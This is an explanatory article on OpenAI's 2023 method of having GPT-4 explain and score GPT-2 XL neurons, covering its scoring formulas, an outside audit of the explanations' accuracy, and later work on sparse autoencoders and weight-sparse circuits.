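On 9 May 2023, Bills and colleagues published a short explanation of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of OpenAI's 2019 language model. OpenAI used GPT-4 both to write the explanations and to grade them.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each neuron outputs one activation per token. OpenAI's method had three steps:

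1. The explainer, GPT-4, receives several texts with the neuron's activation listed for each token, and writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
2. The simulator, also GPT-4, receives only this explanation and a text, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token.
3. A program compares the predictions with the real activations from the subject model, GPT-2 XL. The result is the explanation score.

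The texts in the first step are dataset examples, like the photographs in the earlier work. OpenAI ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and chose the explainer's examples from the 20 that made the neuron fire most, because random texts worked less well, as Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability*, their notes for a university class.

The second step, simulation, was new. Readers of the Circuits articles had to look at pictures and decide whether they agreed with a description. The simulation relied only on the explanation, so its errors showed what the explanation left out or got wrong. Some errors came from the simulator itself, however, because GPT-4 was still worse at this task than people.

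### How the score is calculated

The usual explanation score is the correlation between real and predicted activations:

score = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²)

Here aᵢ is the real activation on token i, sᵢ is the simulator's prediction, and ā and s̄ are the averages. A score of 1 means the two rise and fall in exact proportion, and a score near 0 means they have almost no linear relationship. Correlation suits this task because it ignores scale. Some neurons have much larger activations than others, and the simulator can't infer a neuron's scale from an explanation alone.

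Correlation treats an error the same way whether or not it matters to GPT-2. OpenAI therefore also tried ablation scoring, which puts the simulated activations into GPT-2 in place of the real ones and measures how much its predictions of the next token change. As a baseline, it repeats the measurement with the neuron fixed at its average activation:

ablation score = 1 − (average change with simulated activations) / (average change with the neuron fixed at its average)

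The "change" is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. An explanation scores 1 if the simulated activations leave GPT-2's output as it was, and 0 if they preserve it no better than the constant does. Ablation scores took a lot of computation, and the team found correlation a reasonable substitute, so most of the published scores are correlations. Even a perfect ablation score wouldn't show what a neuron does to the output, because exactly predicted activations reproduce the output whatever the neuron does.

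Because GPT-4 both wrote and graded the explanations, it might have written ones that worked well for another copy of GPT-4 but meant little to a person. The team checked this other risk with human contractors, who tended to prefer the explanations with higher scores. That is good evidence that GPT-4 wasn't writing explanations only it could understand, but people can also prefer an explanation that is plausible but too broad.

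### Why a wrong explanation can score well

The score depends heavily on which texts are given to the simulator. Most neurons fire rarely, so a small random sample may contain few strong activations. A polysemantic neuron may also fire in that sample for several unrelated reasons that no short explanation covers. Scores are higher on the texts that make a neuron fire most, because those texts are more likely to share a subject and they resemble the ones the explainer was given. OpenAI reported scores on random texts and "top-and-random" scores, which use a mixture of top-activating and random texts.

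An invented example shows how this can hide a mistake. Suppose a neuron fires on "stop" only after "don't", and the explanation is "the word stop". On one short text, the activations might be:

| | don't | stop | we | stop | here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The correlation is 60 / √(80 × 120), or about 0.61. On a text where every "stop" follows "don't", the predictions match exactly and the same wrong explanation scores 1. The texts that make this neuron fire most will all contain "don't stop", so the error can show up only in a random text that contains "stop" without "don't" before it.

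A small random sample of texts is unlikely to expose an error that only rare texts reveal. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) calculated the odds for a similar case, in which the score used five top-activating texts and five random ones. If a fraction p of all texts would expose the error, the chance that at least one of the five random texts does so is 1 − (1 − p)⁵, or about 0.5% when p is one in a thousand.

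Leo Gao was the first on the OpenAI team to notice that the explanations were too broad. He found a neuron that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) recalled in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that an explanation covering every "stop" still scored highly.

The problem lay more in the choice of texts than in correlation itself. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) made accurate neuron descriptions too general by randomly doubling the number of inputs each covered, which should lower a sound score. With evenly sampled inputs, correlation fell for 99.9% of neurons, but with top-and-random sampling it fell for only 60%. Of the 18 measures they compared, correlation on evenly sampled inputs was also the best at picking the right description for neurons whose function was already known. Sampling evenly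 would require more computation in OpenAI's method, because neurons that rarely fire need a large sample, and the simulator has to process all of it.

### What OpenAI found in GPT-2

Even with these generous scores, the vast majority of explanations did poorly. OpenAI counted over 1,000 neurons with explanations that scored at least 0.8 and described most of them as not very interesting. The team also found many interesting neurons that GPT-4 had failed to explain well. Dan Mossing looked for neurons whose activations could not be predicted from the average activation for each token, and found some that respond to similes. Steven Bills found one that fires when a pattern breaks.

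Scores were lower in later layers and fell steeply when the team applied the method to larger subject models. This was discouraging because OpenAI eventually wanted to interpret its largest models and detect safety problems in them. Larger explainer models wrote better explanations, but the improvement was slow, and GPT-4's explanations were still worse than the human contractors'.

The team found several ways to raise the scores. One was to ask GPT-4 for possible counterexamples to its explanation, run them through GPT-2, and have GPT-4 revise the explanation using the real activations. This targets errors like the one with "stop", since a counterexample can put the word in a new setting. Another way was to train subject models with a different activation function.

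The largest gain came from explaining directions, which are weighted mixtures of a layer's activations, instead of single neurons. Gao's procedure starts with a random direction and has GPT-4 explain it and simulate its activations. It then holds the simulated values fixed, adjusts the weights to bring the direction's real activations closer to them, and repeats. In layer 10, the resulting directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons, and the average direction scored higher than about 98.5% of the neurons. This suggests that many low scores are due to the neurons themselves, which may have no short description, and not only to GPT-4's weaknesses. But the procedure selects directions for a high score, using the same mixture of texts on which broad explanations score well, so part of the gain may be illusory.

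Wu and Saunders led the project, and Bills and Mossing ran many of the experiments that settled the prompts. Bills also built the explanation and scoring pipeline with Saunders, ran all the work with contractors and compared models of different sizes. Cammarata showed that revision could work, and Henk Tillman then ran the main revision experiments. Wu built the software for ablation, and Mossing ran the final ablation experiments. The authors thanked Olah for discussing the project's direction, as well as Anthropic's interpretability team.

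### The outside audit

Huang and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, tested the explanations that should have been the most reliable. They randomly chose 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8. They described the 1,700 as the top 0.6% of neurons (1,700 of 307,200 is 0.55%), which is consistent with OpenAI's figure of "over 1,000", or more than about 0.3%.

In the audit, the researchers treated each explanation as a claim that the neuron fires on everything the explanation describes and nothing else. To test the first half, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation and put each one in a sentence. To test the second half, they searched a large collection of texts for things that made the neuron fire and asked GPT-3.5 whether these fitted the explanation. In a manual check, more than 95% of the test sentences were judged valid.

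The neurons fired on 64% of the cases that the explanations described (the precision), and the explanations covered 50% of the cases in which the neurons fired (the recall). One neuron, supposedly for days of the week, fired for "Wednesday" in one sentence but not for "Thursday" in another. It also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The explanations were still far better than chance, since randomly chosen neurons almost never matched them. Within this group, explanations with higher scores did not do better in the audit.

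The recall figure may be a little harsh, because the audit counted any activation above zero as firing, while OpenAI had said only that, "according to GPT-4", these explanations cover most of a neuron's top-activating behaviour. A short explanation can be right about the strongest activations but wrong about weak ones, as with the Africa neuron in CLIP. The precision figure is harder to excuse, because about a third of the things an explanation named did not make the neuron fire at all.

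Huang's team then tested whether the neurons had the effects that their explanations implied. GPT-2 completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron carries the year, then giving it the activation it has for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The team ran such tests for numbers, verbs, times and places, which together account for 27% of all the explanations. They altered groups of neurons chosen using GPT-4's explanations, groups chosen at random, and groups whose activations tracked the relevant words most closely.

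On most tasks, the neurons selected using GPT-4's explanations had about as much effect as random ones. They had more effect than random ones on tasks involving numbers, but neurons chosen by tracking the words had far more effect than either. The team never found a task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer as predicted. This is evidence against explaining single neurons, as well as against GPT-4's explanations, because even the best selection method needed hundreds of neurons.

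OpenAI had warned of much of this. It had said that its explanations covered only what makes a neuron fire, not what its firing does. A neuron that fires on full stops, for instance, might help to capitalize the next word or keep count of sentences. OpenAI had also said that the explanations described correlations and could fail on unfamiliar text, and that some neurons might respond to too many things, or to concepts people have no words for. The audit added a measurement of how often the best explanations were wrong on ordinary sentences.

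Huang and colleagues also objected to writing the explanations in English. More than 30% of the explanations contain the phrase "related to", and readers can't tell, for example, whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" includes all Italian food. They thought a programming language might be a better choice because each statement in it has an exact meaning.

### Applying the method to sparse autoencoders

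OpenAI's next large interpretability study dropped single neurons in favour of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder takes the list of activations x at one point in a model, converts it into a much longer list z in which nearly all the entries are zero, and then rebuilds the original list from z. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used in 2024, only the k largest entries survive:

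z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Training adjusts the weights W_enc and W_dec and the offset b so that the rebuilt list x̂ is close to x. The entries of z are called features. Since only a few can be active at once, each tends to specialize, which makes it easier to explain than a polysemantic neuron.

The team trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4, the model that had written the explanations a year earlier. The paper's authors included Gabriel Goh, Wu, Tillman and Alec Radford, as well as Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who had both left OpenAI by the time it appeared. When the team replaced GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with about 10% of GPT-4's computing power. Explaining every feature would therefore have left out much of what GPT-4 had learned. Many of the features also still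 fired for a mixture of things.

The 2023 scoring method did not suit these features. The more specific a feature is, the easier it is for a broad explanation to pass, and checking precision properly with GPT-4 as the simulator would have taken an enormous amount of compute. The team used a less compute-intensive method that shortens a text to the smallest ending that still activates the feature, then replaces tokens one by one to see which matter. The result is an exact pattern of tokens, closer to the formal language that Huang's team had wanted, but it can describe only simple features.

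EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, kept explanations in English but simplified the grading. In a test called detection, a language model is given an explanation and several whole texts, and picks out the texts that should activate the feature. In another, called fuzzing, certain tokens in the texts are marked, and the model judges whether the marks are in the right places. In July 2024 EleutherAI estimated that explaining and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods. The new scores correlated with OpenAI's at 0.61. The tests did not solve the problem of broad explanations, because random texts seldom contain a good counterexample and the graders usually missed wrongly marked tokens.

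Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) later addressed two more weaknesses of the 2023 method in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They gave the explainer model texts from across a feature's range of activation, which produced explanations that covered more of the feature's behaviour but sometimes described its strongest activations less well. They also introduced a score for a feature's effects, which measures how much more likely the explanation becomes given text the subject model generates while the feature is altered, compared with text it generates normally. This score helped with features that are hard to describe simply by what activates them, such as one that makes a model generate words about reputation.

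Other researchers took the method back to images. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), Oikarinen and Weng used SigLIP, a model that matches images with text as CLIP does, to simulate the neurons of vision models, and found that existing explanations of those neurons scored poorly. MAIA, a system that Atkinson and Feucht also describe, has GPT-4V generate and edit images, observe how a neuron responds, and use the results to choose its next test. A modified version of OpenAI's original procedure is also still in use. The *oai_token-act-pair* page on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, lists explanations that newer models such as GPT-4o produced with it.

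### OpenAI's sparse circuits

By December 2024, Atkinson and Feucht were calling OpenAI's interpretability team "departed but not forgotten". But Gao and Mossing were still working on interpretability, and on 13 November 2025 they and four colleagues published a different approach, training a model to be easier to understand from the start.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models with most of their weights forced to zero. Each neuron in these models has only a few dozen connections, compared with thousands in an ordinary model. For each of several simple tasks, the team then removed as much of the model as they could while it could still do the task, and studied what was left.

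One task was to close a Python string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has two neurons in the first layer, one that detects any quotation mark and one that tells single marks from double ones. A later attention component finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), this circuit still does the task without the rest of the model, and the model fails without the circuit's few connections.

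These tests provide the causal evidence that the 2023 explanations lacked. They resemble a commenter's 2020 proposal about the Circuits work, which was to keep only the understood part of a network and see how well it performs. But the circuits for harder tasks were more difficult to explain fully, and large parts of the models remain unexplained. Setting more weights to zero also makes a model of a given size less capable, although increasing the model's size reduces this tradeoff.

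Cost is the main obstacle. In an online post, also titled *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao wrote that the models are extremely expensive to train and run, and that anyone is unlikely to ever train a leading model this way. OpenAI hopes instead to extract sparse circuits from ordinary models or to find cheaper ways to train for interpretability.

Work in both directions continued in 2026. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) found that single weights in sparse models also seem to have understandable roles. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that single neurons in ordinary language models give as sparse an account of the model's computation as sparse autoencoder features do, so they traced circuits through the neurons without first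 training an autoencoder.
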